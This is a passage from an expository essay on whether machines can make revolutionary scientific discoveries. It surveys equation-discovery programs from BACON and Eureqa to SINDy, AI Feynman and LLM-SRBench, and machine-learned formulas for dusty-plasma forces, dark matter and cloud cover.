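2. It can represent, combine and alter concepts of what exists, both everyday concepts and those of science.
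3. It can put the two abilities together to form statements that measurements can test, adjusting the mathematics to suit the concepts and the concepts to suit the mathematics.

Their example shows the difference between the first two. The equation x = y·z is not a theory until someone says what the letters stand for. If they stand for force, mass and acceleration, it is Newton's second law. An equation can also change the concepts it relates. People had ideas of force and mass before 1687, but Newton's equation related them in a new way and so changed what they meant. Kaiser and colleagues think that mathematical science gets its new concepts by combining old ones or relating them differently. Einstein's space-time, for example, combined the older concepts of space and time with a new geometry.

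A theory that changes concepts in this way can also predict things nobody has yet measured. Einstein's general relativity predicted gravitational waves almost a century before physicists detected them. In the nineteenth century Siméon Denis Poisson showed that Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light predicted a bright spot at the center of a round disk's shadow. Poisson meant this to prove the theory absurd, but an experiment showed that the spot exists.

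According to Kaiser and colleagues, symbolic regression fails the second and third conditions because people prescribe the concepts. Even Schmidt and Lipson's program, which started from very little, had "some indication of what variables to consider", as Communications of the ACM reported. Symbolic regression does not fully meet the first condition either, because an ordinary program conjectures formulas but does not derive or prove them.

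The first condition is not necessary for scientific revolutions in general, since Lavoisier and Darwin proved no theorems. Kaiser and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to express every scientific theory formally, as Fisher did with Darwin's, but Fisher did this after the revolution. They restrict their claim to mathematical theories, which is reasonable in an answer to a letter about physical law. Even for those theories, proof is a demanding requirement. Physicists often derive results without a mathematician's rigor, as Planck did in December 1900. A single agent may not need every ability either, since Poisson, not Fresnel, derived the bright spot.

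The second condition is much harder to drop. A theory that uses only its predecessor's concepts, with their old meanings, would not be revolutionary even in the weaker sense that Weinberg accepted. A machine could still set off a revolution by finding a formula that led people to change their concepts, but then the people would have met the condition rather than the machine.

The conditions are not sufficient, and Kaiser and colleagues do not say they are. Competent theoretical physicists meet all three, and hardly any of them start a revolution. Le Verrier met them too, and after predicting Neptune he proposed Vulcan, a planet that does not exist. An agent with these abilities could produce new theories indefinitely, nearly all of them wrong. The conditions omit experiments and whatever it takes to decide which accepted belief to give up. They also omit persuading other scientists, although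 Kaiser and colleagues do propose a measure of how intelligible a theory is.

So the conditions describe an entry requirement more than a mechanism, and machines have come closer to meeting some of them than others. In 2024 Kaiser and colleagues saw only "a modicum" of reasoning ability in language models and warned that even this might be an illusion. The first condition now looks much less demanding, since Jedlička lists theorem proving among the things AI systems have done that seemed out of reach until recently. Evidence on the other two is harder to get, because someone must judge whether a concept is new.

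### No known mechanism and no possible mechanism

The claim that there is no known mechanism depends on what people know at the time. It was true in 2009, and it would become false if someone described a process that produces revolutionary theories and showed it working. A list of necessary conditions does not make it false, but does make it less discouraging, because researchers can work on the conditions one at a time.

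Failures by particular machines support the claim only for those machines. King told AIhub in March 2026 that AI systems had nowhere near the cleverness of Einstein's 1905 paper, which opens with a philosophical problem about electricity and magnets. In the same interview, he said he expected them to overtake human scientists eventually.

Showing that no mechanism is possible requires an argument from principle, however many failures there have been. *Popper, Kuhn, Lakatos and Aim-Oriented Empiricism* comes close to supplying one. It argues, as a criticism of Kuhn, that if a new paradigm is incommensurable with the old, as he held, then it seems impossible to give any rational procedure for creating good new paradigms. This would apply equally to people. Since people did create quantum mechanics, either the premise is false or a revolution does not need a rational procedure, and in both cases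 the argument gives no objection specific to machines.

A different argument comes from Kuhn's account of scientific training. As King and colleagues explain it, he held that scientists learn judgment from worked examples, and that no set of rules abstracted from the examples can replace them. This is a serious problem for a program like Adam, whose knowledge consists of explicit logical statements, but much less of one for a neural network, which learns from examples. Kuhn's point may even favor modern machine learning over the kind of program Anderson and Abrahams criticized.

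In a more recent version of the doubt, *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) describes language models as extremely good at recombining existing knowledge and leaves open whether they can do more. It warns that if they cannot, science may get a flood of incremental results while real paradigm shifts become rarer. This is a reasonable worry about how people will use the machines, but the example of space-time weakens it as an argument about what machines can do. If Kaiser and colleagues are right that new concepts are combinations of old ones, then the ability to recombine is part of what a revolution needs, and the hard part is finding the rare combination worth having.

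The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told Scientific American that human researchers draw on lived experience, while AI systems have only the data people give them. This difference might explain the limits of current systems, but it is not a barrier in principle, because engineers can connect a model to robots and instruments.

Another, more general reason to think a machine could produce a scientific revolution is that Einstein's brain was a physical system and it produced relativity. Anyone who says no machine could do the same has to identify something that brains do and machines cannot. Anderson and Abrahams did not try to do this in the sentences that others have quoted from their letter.

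Their wording has another weakness, which neither side could have noticed in 2009. They assumed that a machine capable of revolutionary science would have a mechanism that physicists could see. Adam's programmers could point to the step that produced each hypothesis, but nobody can do that with a language model. "We don't know what the mechanism is," King told AIhub, and he could not remember another technology of such importance that people understood so little. A language model might one day produce a revolutionary theory even though physicists could find no mechanism in it, and looking for one would then have been the wrong test.

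## Programs that find equations in data

Most programs that search for equations, unlike language models, work in steps that a person can follow. Four influential ones appeared between 1977 and 2020, and each leaves a different part of the work to people.

### BACON and Kepler's third law

Patrick Langley of Carnegie Mellon University presented the oldest of these programs in a short 1977 paper, *BACON*. The program finds simple laws like those of the early physicists. He and several colleagues, including Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, developed at least six versions of it. They named it after Francis Bacon, the philosopher who wanted science to work up from observations to general laws.

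The input is a table of measurements. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, give the three rules that do the basic work:

1. If two quantities increase together, define their ratio and examine it.
2. If one increases as the other decreases, define their product and examine it.
3. If a quantity stays nearly constant, propose that it always has that value.

The program treats the ratios and products it defines like measured quantities, so it can combine them into further ratios and products.

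Kepler's third law relates a planet's average distance from the sun, D, to the time it takes to go round once, P. Here D is in multiples of the earth's distance and P is in years:

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.439 | 2.283 | 1.001 |

D and P increase together, so the program applies the first rule and computes D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so it applies the second rule and multiplies them to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it applies the second rule again and multiplies them to get D³/P², which is close to 1 for every planet. Using the third rule, the program proposes that D³/P² is always 1, which is Kepler's law.

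When there are more variables, the program holds all but one of them fixed and finds a relation. Then it changes a second variable and looks for a pattern in how the constants of the first relation change. Langley (1979) reported in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* that the third version of the program found forms of the ideal gas law, Coulomb's law and Ohm's law in this way.

Some inputs are names instead of numbers. Around 1760 the Scottish chemist Joseph Black worked out what temperature two liquids reach when they mix:

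c₁m₁t₁ + c₂m₂t₂ = (c₁m₁ + c₂m₂)f

Here m is the mass of each liquid, t its starting temperature, f the final temperature, and c the specific heat of each substance. *Studying Scientific Discovery by Computer Simulation* (Bradshaw, Langley and Simon, 1983) explains how BACON found the equation without a column for c in its data. The program first found how f depends on the masses and temperatures when both liquids are water. When mercury replaced the water in one container, the constants changed, and the only other difference in the table was the name of the liquid. So the program assigned each liquid a number, which came to 1.0 for water, 0.033 for mercury and 0.456 for alcohol. At first these numbers explained nothing, because the program had calculated them from the results they were supposed to explain. They began to explain something when the liquid in the other container changed too,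 because the same numbers then fitted measurements that had not been used to calculate them.

This is a modest case of concept formation. People had told the program that the identity of the liquid might matter but had not given it the concept of specific heat. Bradshaw and colleagues also admit that Black probably did not proceed this way. He distinguished the quantity of heat in a body from its intensity, which a thermometer measures. His predecessors had confused the two. With that distinction and the assumption that mixing conserves heat, the law follows with hardly any search.

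BACON was poor at finding the limits of its laws. Black's law, for example, fails when a liquid freezes or boils. Jan Zytkow wrote a successor, FAHRENHEIT, that raised and lowered each variable until the law failed. For 0.1 kg of water at 30 degrees and 5 kg of mercury, it found that the law held only if the mercury started between −18 and 142 degrees, then found a second law for how those limits change with the temperature of the water. BACON also worked through every combination of the input values it received and never used earlier results to choose an experiment. BACON's sixth version handled noisy measurements better, but the user had to tell it which forms of equation to try, such as y = ax² + bx + c, according to *The Search for Regularity* (Langley, Zytkow and colleagues, 1984).

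### The dispute over BACON

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi objected in the 1980s that BACON solved problems that people had already found. As Liu (1996) summarises him, a real discoverer starts without the problem, the method or the solution, and the hardest parts are recognising the solution and proving it to others. BACON started with the problem and a suitable method. In 1992 the philosopher David Chalmers and the cognitive scientists Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter similarly argued that Kepler had to work out which quantities to compare, whereas BACON began with only the two right columns of data.

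The historical details make this worse for BACON. Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, points out that the first version worked on invented planets, with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27. Its makers said openly that they had contrived the numbers to fit Kepler's law. The same three planets also fit

P = 11D²/60 + 17D/12 − 6/10

exactly. For a fourth planet at distance 16, Kepler's law gives a period of 64 and this formula gives 69, but no fourth planet was in the table. Heeffer concludes that BACON found Kepler's law because its makers had set up the rules to find it. That is partly right. Bradshaw and colleagues say that they debugged the early versions mainly on Kepler's, Ohm's and Snell's laws. They also say that they had not built the program with Black's law in mind, and it found that one too.

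Heeffer's other example is harder to answer. Snell's law, or the sine law, describes how light bends when it passes from air into water: the sine of the angle at which it arrives is a fixed multiple of the sine of the angle at which it continues. BACON's makers gave the fourth version the sines. For many centuries, though, the main authority was Ptolemy's table, which lists angles. Heeffer fitted a curve to it and found that Ptolemy's figures for air and water match a quadratic perfectly. In degrees, it is

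r = 0.825i − 0.0025i²

where i is the angle of arrival and r the angle after bending. This isn't the sine law, and real light does not follow it. The figures match because someone had smoothed them. From each row to the next, the increase in r shrinks by exactly half a degree. A program that trusted the table would have discovered the rule for smoothing it. Kepler worked with a later version of the same table, and he saw that its author had tampered with the numbers.

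Simon accepted part of the criticism. According to Liu, he and two colleagues had conceded as early as 1962 that such programs relied on programmers to supply significant problems. But he denied that finding a problem takes a different kind of thinking from solving one. In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon (1987) compared finding a problem to noticing gold in the rocks while picking wildflowers. He argued that scientists find new problems when something surprises them while they work on an old one, and that surprise requires an expectation, which a program can have. With Deepak Kulkarni he had written KEKADA, which simulated how Hans Krebs discovered the way the body makes urea. When a result differed from what KEKADA predicted, it started looking for an explanation. Kuhn makes much the same point about people in his account of Roentgen and the glowing screen.

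Simon also granted that suitable data have to come first. His example was the number of times each word occurs in a book. About half of the different words occur once, a sixth twice and a twelfth three times, which fits the formula 1/(n(n + 1)) for the fraction of words that occur n times. He thought he had first seen such data in about 1936, and he explained them in 1954. He found the formula by the sort of search that BACON performs. To explain it, he had to picture a book growing one word at a time, with common words more likely to come up again, and nothing in the counts suggested that picture.

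One experiment supports both sides of the debate. *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* reports that four of fourteen people found Kepler's third law when they received the planets' distances and periods without being told what the numbers were. Their searches resembled BACON's, so its rules fairly describe what people do with two columns of figures. But if four of fourteen people can find the law this way, this step was probably not what took Kepler so long. By his own account, he had worked on Tycho Brahe's observations for seventeen years. He thought of the law on 8 March 1618, rejected it after a calculation went wrong, and came back to it on 15 May.

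### Eureqa's search

Eureqa, the program that Anderson and Abrahams considered in 2009, needs less guidance than BACON did about the form of the equation. Schmidt and Lipson published one sequence of formulas from its search for the equation of an ellipse, each derived from the one before and scored so that 0 is perfect. The first was a random formula, x + x − c − y, which scored −1.42. After eight changes it had become (x + y − c)·y + k·x·x, which scored −0.91, and a better value of c raised the score to −0.30. The program then replaced c with sin(x), taken from another formula, and the score rose to −0.07. A mutation changed sin(x) to x, so the two x's in the brackets cancelled and left y² + kx², the equation of an ellipse.

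A formula is easy to score when it has to predict one column of the data. A conservation law has no column to predict, because it is a formula whose value stays constant while the system moves. Infinitely many useless formulas also stay constant. For example, sin²x + cos²x equals 1 for every value of x, so it is constant for any pendulum but doesn't describe how the pendulum moves.

Schmidt and Lipson's answer was to test whether a formula predicts how the variables change relative to each other. Suppose the weight on a pendulum hangs 5 units from its pivot, at x = 3 across and y = 4 down. A moment later x has grown by 0.04 and y has shrunk by 0.03, so the ratio Δx/Δy is −4/3. Now take the candidate f = x² + y². If f is to stay constant, calculus requires the ratio to be

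−(∂f/∂y)/(∂f/∂x) = −2y/2x = −4/3

which matches. For sin²x + cos²x, both derivatives are zero, so it predicts no ratio at all and gets no credit. The score for a candidate comes from the average mismatch over the whole recording.

What the program finds depends on which variables it receives, as Schmidt and Lipson say themselves. From a pendulum's positions alone it found a circle. With velocities it found energy laws, and with accelerations it found Newton's second law. For the double pendulum, with angles θ₁ and θ₂ and angular velocities ω₁ and ω₂, it found that

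k₁ω₁² + k₂ω₂² + k₃ω₁ω₂ cos(θ₁ − θ₂) − k₄ cos θ₁ − k₅ cos θ₂

stays constant. The first three terms are the energy of motion and the last two are the energy of height. This search took 30 to 40 hours on 32 processor cores, compared with a few minutes for a single mass on springs. When Schmidt and Lipson started it with terms from the equations of simpler systems, it took 7 or 8 hours.

The results also depended on which recordings the program was given. With only fast, chaotic swings, it found conservation of angular momentum, which is roughly true when a double pendulum moves so fast that gravity has little effect. Slow swings alone led it to small-angle approximations. It found the exact energy law after Schmidt and Lipson combined the two kinds of recording. A person also had to choose from the program's list of about ten formulas, which ranged from short and rough to long and accurate.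 That choice was fairly mechanical here, since accuracy jumped sharply at a certain length and the formula at the jump was always the correct law.

### How much physics was in the score

The most damaging criticism of Eureqa concerns the claim that it used no prior knowledge of physics. Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, first show that the published score cannot work for systems with more than two variables. For these systems, Schmidt and Lipson replaced the ordinary derivatives with

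δf/δx = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂y)(dy/dx)
δf/δy = ∂f/∂y + (∂f/∂x)(dx/dy)

and took dy/dx and dx/dy from the data. Multiplying the first line by dx/dy gives the second line. The ratio of the two is therefore dx/dy for every possible f, and the score compares the data with themselves. Hillar and Sommer ran this score on Schmidt and Lipson's own recordings of an oscillator, and it came out the same for every formula they tried.

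Since the program did find the right laws, it presumably used some other score. Hillar and Sommer think that it compared the ratio of the ordinary derivatives with the ratio in the data, ignoring the sign. If y is the velocity that belongs to the position x, a perfect match means

(dy/dt)(∂f/∂y) + y(∂f/∂x) = 0

A system's energy satisfies this condition because of Hamilton's equations, one way of writing classical mechanics. With a minus sign in the middle, the condition amounts to Newton's second law for simple systems. They argue that either way, the score contained the physics that the program was supposed to discover.

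*Science* rejected their comment. Schmidt rebutted an earlier version, *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (2009), the same year. The first objection is a short piece of algebra and is correct. It shows an error in the description but leaves open what the program actually computed. The second objection is stronger for a double pendulum than for a single one. For a single pendulum, y is dx/dt, so the condition requires only that f stay constant over time, which a person could ask for without knowing any mechanics. In a double pendulum, energy passes back and forth between the two arms, so a quantity can stay constant overall without meeting the condition for each position and its velocity separately. Requiring the condition for each pair adds an assumption, which would come from Hamilton's equations.

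Even on the more charitable reading, Schmidt and Lipson, not their program, chose to look for conserved quantities, because physicists had learned over some three centuries that these are worth finding. The program did find the right formula among an enormous number of wrong ones, which is useful enough that Eureqa became a commercial product. It is now part of the DataRobot software suite, according to *SynPAT* (2025), a paper on a system for generating artificial physical theories.

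### SINDy

In 2016 Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz published a method that does without evolving formulas. They called it SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics. It rests on the assumption that the law for how a system changes has only a few terms. In matrix form, the method solves

dX/dt = Θ(X)Ξ

X is a table with one row for each moment and one column for each measured variable. For a mass on a spring, the columns could be position x and velocity v. The left side contains the rates of change, estimated from the differences between rows. Θ(X) is a library, a wider table whose columns are all the terms that might appear in the law, such as 1, x, v, x², xv and v². Ξ contains the unknown coefficients.

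Suppose that the true law for the spring, with some friction, is dv/dt = −2x − 0.5v. An ordinary least-squares fit to slightly noisy readings uses every term in the library and might give

dv/dt = 0.02 − 1.97x − 0.52v + 0.03x² − 0.01xv + 0.02v²

The method sets every coefficient with magnitude below some threshold, say 0.1, to zero. It then fits again with only the remaining terms, x and v, and gets perhaps −2.01x − 0.49v. It repeats these two steps until no more terms drop out. The same procedure for position leaves dx/dt = v.

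Each round is a routine calculation, so the method is much faster than evolving formulas. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz used it to recover the Lorenz equations, a chaotic system with three variables, and a simple model of the eddies behind a cylinder in a flowing liquid. By their account, experts had taken nearly thirty years to work out that model.

The library is the method's weak point. A pendulum's acceleration depends on sin θ, but if the library contains only powers of θ, the method can at best find an approximation, roughly θ − θ³/6. This is excellent for small swings, but at 3 radians, with the pendulum almost upside down, it gives −1.5 where the sine is 0.14. Eureqa also approximated with powers of the angle when it wasn't given sine and cosine. Noise is another difficulty, because small errors in position become large errors in the rate of change. The method also assumes that the law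 has few terms, but a law that is short in one set of coordinates can be very long in another. Somebody has to choose the coordinates before the method starts, although some later systems search for them as well.

### AI Feynman

Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark of MIT designed their 2020 program, AI Feynman, around features common in physics formulas. They tested it on 100 equations from Richard Feynman's textbook lectures. For each equation, the program received a table of numbers calculated from it, along with the units of every variable.

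Newton's law of gravity shows how the program works. The force between two bodies depends on nine quantities: the constant G, the two masses and three position coordinates for each body.

1. Dimensional analysis comes first. Both sides of an equation must have the same units, so the program can combine the nine quantities into six pure numbers, such as the ratio of the masses.
2. It trains a neural network on the table, so that it can estimate the answer at points that the table does not contain.
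3. It uses the network to test for symmetry. If adding the same amount to two variables leaves the answer unchanged, only their difference matters. For gravity this happens twice, which reduces six variables to four.
4. It tests whether the unknown function splits into a sum or a product of parts with no variables in common. The ratio of the masses comes out as a separate factor.
5. It tries to identify what remains, either by fitting a polynomial or by running through all short formulas in order of length. Here one over the remaining part is a polynomial, the square of the distance.

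Splitting greatly reduces the number of strings to search. With ten symbols to choose from, there are ten billion strings of ten symbols but only 100,000 strings of five, so one long search has to cover about 50,000 times as many strings as two short ones.

AI Feynman found all 100 equations, while Eureqa, the best earlier software, found 71. On a harder set from more advanced textbooks, AI Feynman found 90 percent and Eureqa found 15 percent. The result shows that general knowledge about the form of physical laws greatly helps the search. Physicists use the same knowledge, so it's fair to build it into the program.

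The tables were much easier to work with than real measurements, though. One of the 100 equations is a version of Planck's radiation formula. Its table has a column for h, the constant that Planck had to introduce in 1900, with a different value in every row. No laboratory could have produced this table, because h does not vary in nature, and in 1900 nobody would have known to include a column for it.

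### Language models and LLM-SRBench

Eureqa changes its formulas at random. Since about 2024, researchers have used language models to propose formulas instead. The model reads a description of the variables in words and writes several candidate equations, usually as short pieces of code with blanks for the constants. An ordinary fitting program fills in the blanks and measures the errors. The best candidates and their scores then go back to the model, which writes new ones. A model trained on physics textbooks will try a restoring force for a spring or a drag term for something moving through air long before it tries a physically meaningless term such as the cosine of a mass.

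A language model's training text also makes its results hard to interpret. If the problem description mentions two masses, a distance and a force, the model can produce Newton's law of gravitation without using the data. The hundred Feynman equations are no use for testing whether such a model can find laws from data, because they come from one of the best-known physics textbooks.

*LLM-SRBench* (2025) was an attempt to get around this with 239 problems in two groups. The first group has 111 familiar equations in unfamiliar form. *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026), which uses the benchmark, describes the procedure. It takes one of the inputs of a known equation, makes it the new target and solves for it. From Newton's law, for example, one could ask for the distance in terms of the force and the masses:

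r = √(Gm₁m₂/F)

The new problem comes with a new description in words. The second group has 128 invented problems from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science. Each problem's equation combines terms that scientists use with plausible terms that the benchmark's makers added, so the complete equation should not be in any book.

The first group only partly guards against recall, because a model that recognises gravity behind the new wording can recall the law and rearrange it with school algebra. The second group is a better safeguard, since recall can supply only some of the terms. The benchmark checks whether a formula is correct as well as whether it fits the data.

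In April 2025 the best combination of method and model scored 31 percent on the benchmark. This published baseline comes from language models several generations older than those of late 2026, so it shows that the problems were hard for models at the time, but not how well current ones would do. It also measures something different from AI Feynman's 100 out of 100, so the lower score doesn't mean that the field went backwards. AI Feynman worked on textbook equations that it had no way of recalling, and it was given the units.

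### What a rediscovery can show

In 1984, Langley and colleagues said they wanted methods that were sufficient for making discoveries, whether or not scientists had used them. The programs met that standard. Given data on the right variables, a mechanical search can find Kepler's law, the energy of a double pendulum and every equation on an undergraduate formula sheet, and anyone can read how it found them.

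People have become famous for the same kind of search. In 1884 Johann Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, heard a lecture that mentioned the wavelengths of the four known lines in the light from hydrogen. He found a formula that fitted all four and correctly predicted further lines. Bradshaw and colleagues call this pure induction, because no theory explained the formula until Niels Bohr's, about thirty years later. Balmer had not chosen the variable or made the measurements, but he still gets the credit, as Coulomb does. A program that finds an equation in the same way should get credit too.

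But Balmer didn't know the answer in advance, and the people who test a program on Kepler's law do. They know which columns to include, how much error to allow and when to stop. Heeffer's example of what can go wrong without that knowledge is the Titius–Bode law, an eighteenth-century formula for the distances of the planets:

a = 0.4 + 0.3k, with k = 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on

The Titius-Bode formula fitted the known planets' distances from the sun well. Astronomers then found Uranus at 19.2 times the earth's distance, close to the formula's 19.6, and the dwarf planet Ceres at 2.8, which matched the formula. After passing these two tests on new objects, the formula failed for Neptune, giving 38.8 when the actual distance is 30.1. No theory of gravity requires it. A program could easily find the formula, and nothing in the table of planetary data would distinguish it from Kepler's law.

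BACON rediscovered Kepler's law by discarding evidence for a better one. The last column of the Kepler table has 1.001 for Jupiter. Rounding affects that figure, but more exact measurements still give about 1.001. In Newton's version of the law, the constant depends on the combined mass of the sun and the planet, and Jupiter has about a thousandth of the sun's mass. BACON's third rule treats 1.001 as 1 and stops, which is the right decision for someone who wants Kepler's law. A stricter rule would have rejected the law because of Mercury's 0.998, which is further from 1 but differs from it only because of rounding. The people who ran the program could set its tolerance sensibly because they already knew Newton's version.

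## Formulas that were new, and whether they are laws

When BACON rediscovered Kepler's law, its developers could check the result against the known law. Since 2020, several groups have used machine learning to find relations that nobody had written down, so they had no answer to check against. To count as a law, such a formula must hold beyond its original data and predict untried cases. The case for it is stronger if physicists can derive it from theory they already trust and if researchers outside the original group use it.

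### Forces between dust particles

A plasma is a gas in which many atoms have split into electrons and positively charged ions. Specks of dust in a plasma pick up electrons, become negatively charged and repel one another. Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023), in *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, studied these forces at Emory University by floating 9 to 18 tiny plastic spheres in argon plasma, a few millimetres above a metal electrode. Ions stream down past each sphere and form a patch of positive charge below it, called an ion wake. The wake attracts spheres that float lower down, but those spheres do not pull back with equal force, so physicists call the forces non-reciprocal. This does not violate Newton's third law, because the streaming ions account for the difference.

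In five experiments, Yu and colleagues followed the spheres in three dimensions with a moving sheet of laser light and a high-speed camera. They assumed that each sphere's horizontal acceleration has three parts:

acceleration = (push from the other spheres) + (push from the surroundings) − (drag coefficient × velocity)

The researchers trained three small neural networks together, one for each part. The first received only the distance between two spheres, their heights and a marker for the size of each. The researchers couldn't weigh the spheres, so they used each sphere's average height as the marker, since heavier ones float lower.

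On parts of the recordings that it had not trained on, the model accounted for more than 99 percent of the variance in acceleration. The physicist Ilya Nemenman, one of the paper's senior authors, described this as "an accuracy of more than 99%" in Emory University's *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in Dusty Plasma* (2025). The average error is larger than that suggests. The study estimates it as the square root of the unexplained share of the variance, or between 6 and 9 percent in the five experiments. The study has no earlier result to compare with, because Yu and colleagues knew of no other method that infers forces while treating every particle as an individual.

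An accurate total can hide errors in its parts, so they calculated each sphere's mass twice, once from the drag network and once from the network for the forces between spheres. The two estimates agreed well.

The most interesting result concerns how a sphere's charge depends on its mass. In the standard theory, charge is proportional to the sphere's radius, and so to its mass to the power 1/3. Yu and colleagues found powers from 0.30 to 0.80, with higher values at higher gas pressure. A sphere four times as heavy as another should carry about 1.6 times the charge, but at a power of 0.80 it carries about three times the charge. The theory ignores collisions between ions and gas atoms, but including them should lower the predicted power below 1/3 and widen the mismatch, for which Yu and colleagues offer no explanation.

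To see whether their method had created the effect, they simulated spheres that obey the standard theory and trained the same model on them. The model gave a power of 0.31, so the method probably did not create the departures in the real data. The trend with pressure is less certain, because the five experiments covered only three pressures, between 0.75 and 1.2 pascals.

They also found that the screening length, the distance over which the plasma weakens the repulsion, varied by almost a factor of three with the size of the spheres. In the usual theory it depends only on the plasma. This was less surprising, because experiments on vibrating dust particles had already reported that it increased with particle size.

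Both results come from fitting the network's output to a formula that physicists already had:

F = (A/ρ)(1/ρ + 1/λ)e^(−ρ/λ)

Here F is the force, ρ the horizontal distance between two spheres at the same height, λ the screening length, and A a number that depends on the two charges. The formula leaves out the ion wakes and visibly departs from the network's curves at some distances. The study offers no better formula. The new force law exists only as curves that the network can produce for any pair of spheres, so the network's contribution was closer to very sensitive measurement than to theory.

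People built a great deal into the model: Newton's second law, the three-way split, drag proportional to velocity, and the assumption that spheres act on each other in pairs. According to Emory University, finding the right structure for the network took more than a year of weekly meetings. Yu and Burton reported in a conference abstract that the model fails where the force between two particles depends on the others around them. It also can't infer forces between spheres more than 1.2 mm apart.

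The paper appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2025 and won one of the journal's six annual prizes (Emory University, *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics*, 2026). The prize recognizes the result but does not test it, which would require another laboratory to measure the charges at more pressures. Later papers cite the result without testing it. *Nonreciprocal interactions drive intermittent melting of Coulomb clusters* (Shu, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, explains why small clusters of spheres suddenly "melt" into a gas-like state. Non-reciprocal forces are essential to the explanation, but the simulations use a standard model, with one screening length for all the spheres and a cloud of positive charge below each. *Sparse identification of effective microparticle interaction potential in dusty plasma* (Howe, Matthews and colleagues, 2026)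 describes the Emory work as prior research and then tries SINDy on simulated pairs of particles whose force law is already known.

*Ion wake-mediated dust interactions under PK-4 conditions* (2026) used machine learning on simulation data to build a compact expression for the electric potential around dust in an experiment on the International Space Station. The expression adds a bell-shaped wake to the usual screened charge. The field in that experiment keeps reversing, so wakes form on both sides of a particle. The expression may be a useful effective law for that kind of plasma, but it needs changes where wakes form on only one side, as in the Emory chamber.

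### A formula for dark matter

In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) did find a formula, though they worked from a simulated universe rather than from measurements, as the dusty-plasma network had. Most matter in the universe is dark matter, which gathers in clumps called halos. They wanted to predict the overdensity at each halo, meaning how far the density of matter there exceeds the average, from the halo's own mass and the masses and positions of its neighbors. Their data came from one simulation with 215,854 halos.

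They first trained a graph network with two parts. The first part takes a halo and one neighbor and produces a "message", a short list of numbers. The program adds up the messages from all the neighbors, and the second part turns the sum into a prediction. A penalty during training discouraged long messages, and by the end only one number in each message mattered. They then ran Eureqa on each part separately, which shortens the search for the same reason that splitting an equation helps AI Feynman.

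The result for halo i was

δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ/(C₂ + C₃Mᵢ)

eᵢ = the sum over neighbors j of (C₄ + Mⱼ)/(C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇)

where δ is the overdensity, M is mass, r is the distance between two halos and the seven C's are fitted constants. Heavy neighbors count for more and distant ones for less, as one would expect.

The new formula had an average error of 0.088, about a quarter less than the 0.121 of a simpler formula that adds up all the mass within about 60 million light years. The comparison is not very demanding, because Cranmer and colleagues wrote the simpler formula as a baseline and it has only three fitted constants. A second new formula, which used the halos' velocities instead of their masses, had an error of 0.120, no real improvement on the baseline. It could still be useful, because astronomers can observe velocities more directly than masses.

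The better evidence comes from a test outside the training range. Cranmer and colleagues removed the densest fifth of the halos, repeated the whole procedure and got a formula of the same form. Then they tried it on the halos they had removed:

| Average error | Halos used in training | Densest halos, removed from training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

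The network fitted its training data better than the formula did, but it did much worse on the new halos, while the formula's accuracy hardly changed. Boyle's law differs from the student's polynomial in the same way, and this is a good reason to want a formula even when a black-box predictor is more accurate.

However, all the halos came from one simulated universe at one moment. The simulation uses a known law of gravity to calculate how matter moves, so the formula summarises some consequences of that law. The seven constants might well be different in a universe with more dark matter, or in the same universe five billion years earlier. Cranmer and colleagues called their result "a new law for cosmological dark matter" but left its interpretation to a later study, and they did not test it against astronomical observations.

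### Clouds and ocean eddies

Climate models divide the atmosphere into boxes 50 to 100 km wide. Clouds are often smaller than that, so a model needs a formula for how much of each box they cover. The formula in ICON, a German climate model, dates from 1989 and relies almost entirely on relative humidity.

Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, looked for a better one in simulations detailed enough to show individual storms. They averaged the results over boxes about 80 km wide and began with 24 possible inputs. Neural networks helped them choose the five most informative, and symbolic regression then produced some 600 equations. People picked the winner for its accuracy, its simplicity and its agreement with physical rules, for example that more humidity must not mean less cloud. It has the form

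cover = I₁(humidity, temperature) + I₂(change in humidity with height) − 1/(w/1.16 + i/0.31 + 1.06)

where w and i are the milligrams of cloud water and ice per kilogram of air. At average humidity and temperature, I₁ is 0.44. If humidity does not change with height, I₂ is zero. With 10 mg of water and no ice, the last term is −0.10 and clouds cover 34 percent of the box. With neither water nor ice the last term is −0.94, the total is negative and the model sets the cover to zero.

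The equation's typical error was about 10 percentage points, compared with about 14 for the best polynomial. The three older formulas that Grundner and colleagues tried did worse than the polynomial, while a neural network with all 24 inputs had an error of 5.5 points. The equation also broke the rule about humidity in about 1 percent of cases, so the researchers corrected it by hand.

Grundner and colleagues tested the equation on new data from a reanalysis, a record of past weather that combines observations with a weather model. It explained less than 15 percent of the variance, and so did every other method they tried. Then they refitted the constants using a single column of air at a single moment, and the equation had the lowest error. With much more data, the better neural networks had lower error than the equation. The form of the equation therefore carried over to the new data, but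 some of its constants changed by a factor of two or more.

Different constants for different datasets would not by themselves stop the formula from being a law, since Hooke's law holds for springs of different stiffness. But the two datasets describe the same atmosphere, so at least some of the constants must reflect how each dataset represents clouds.

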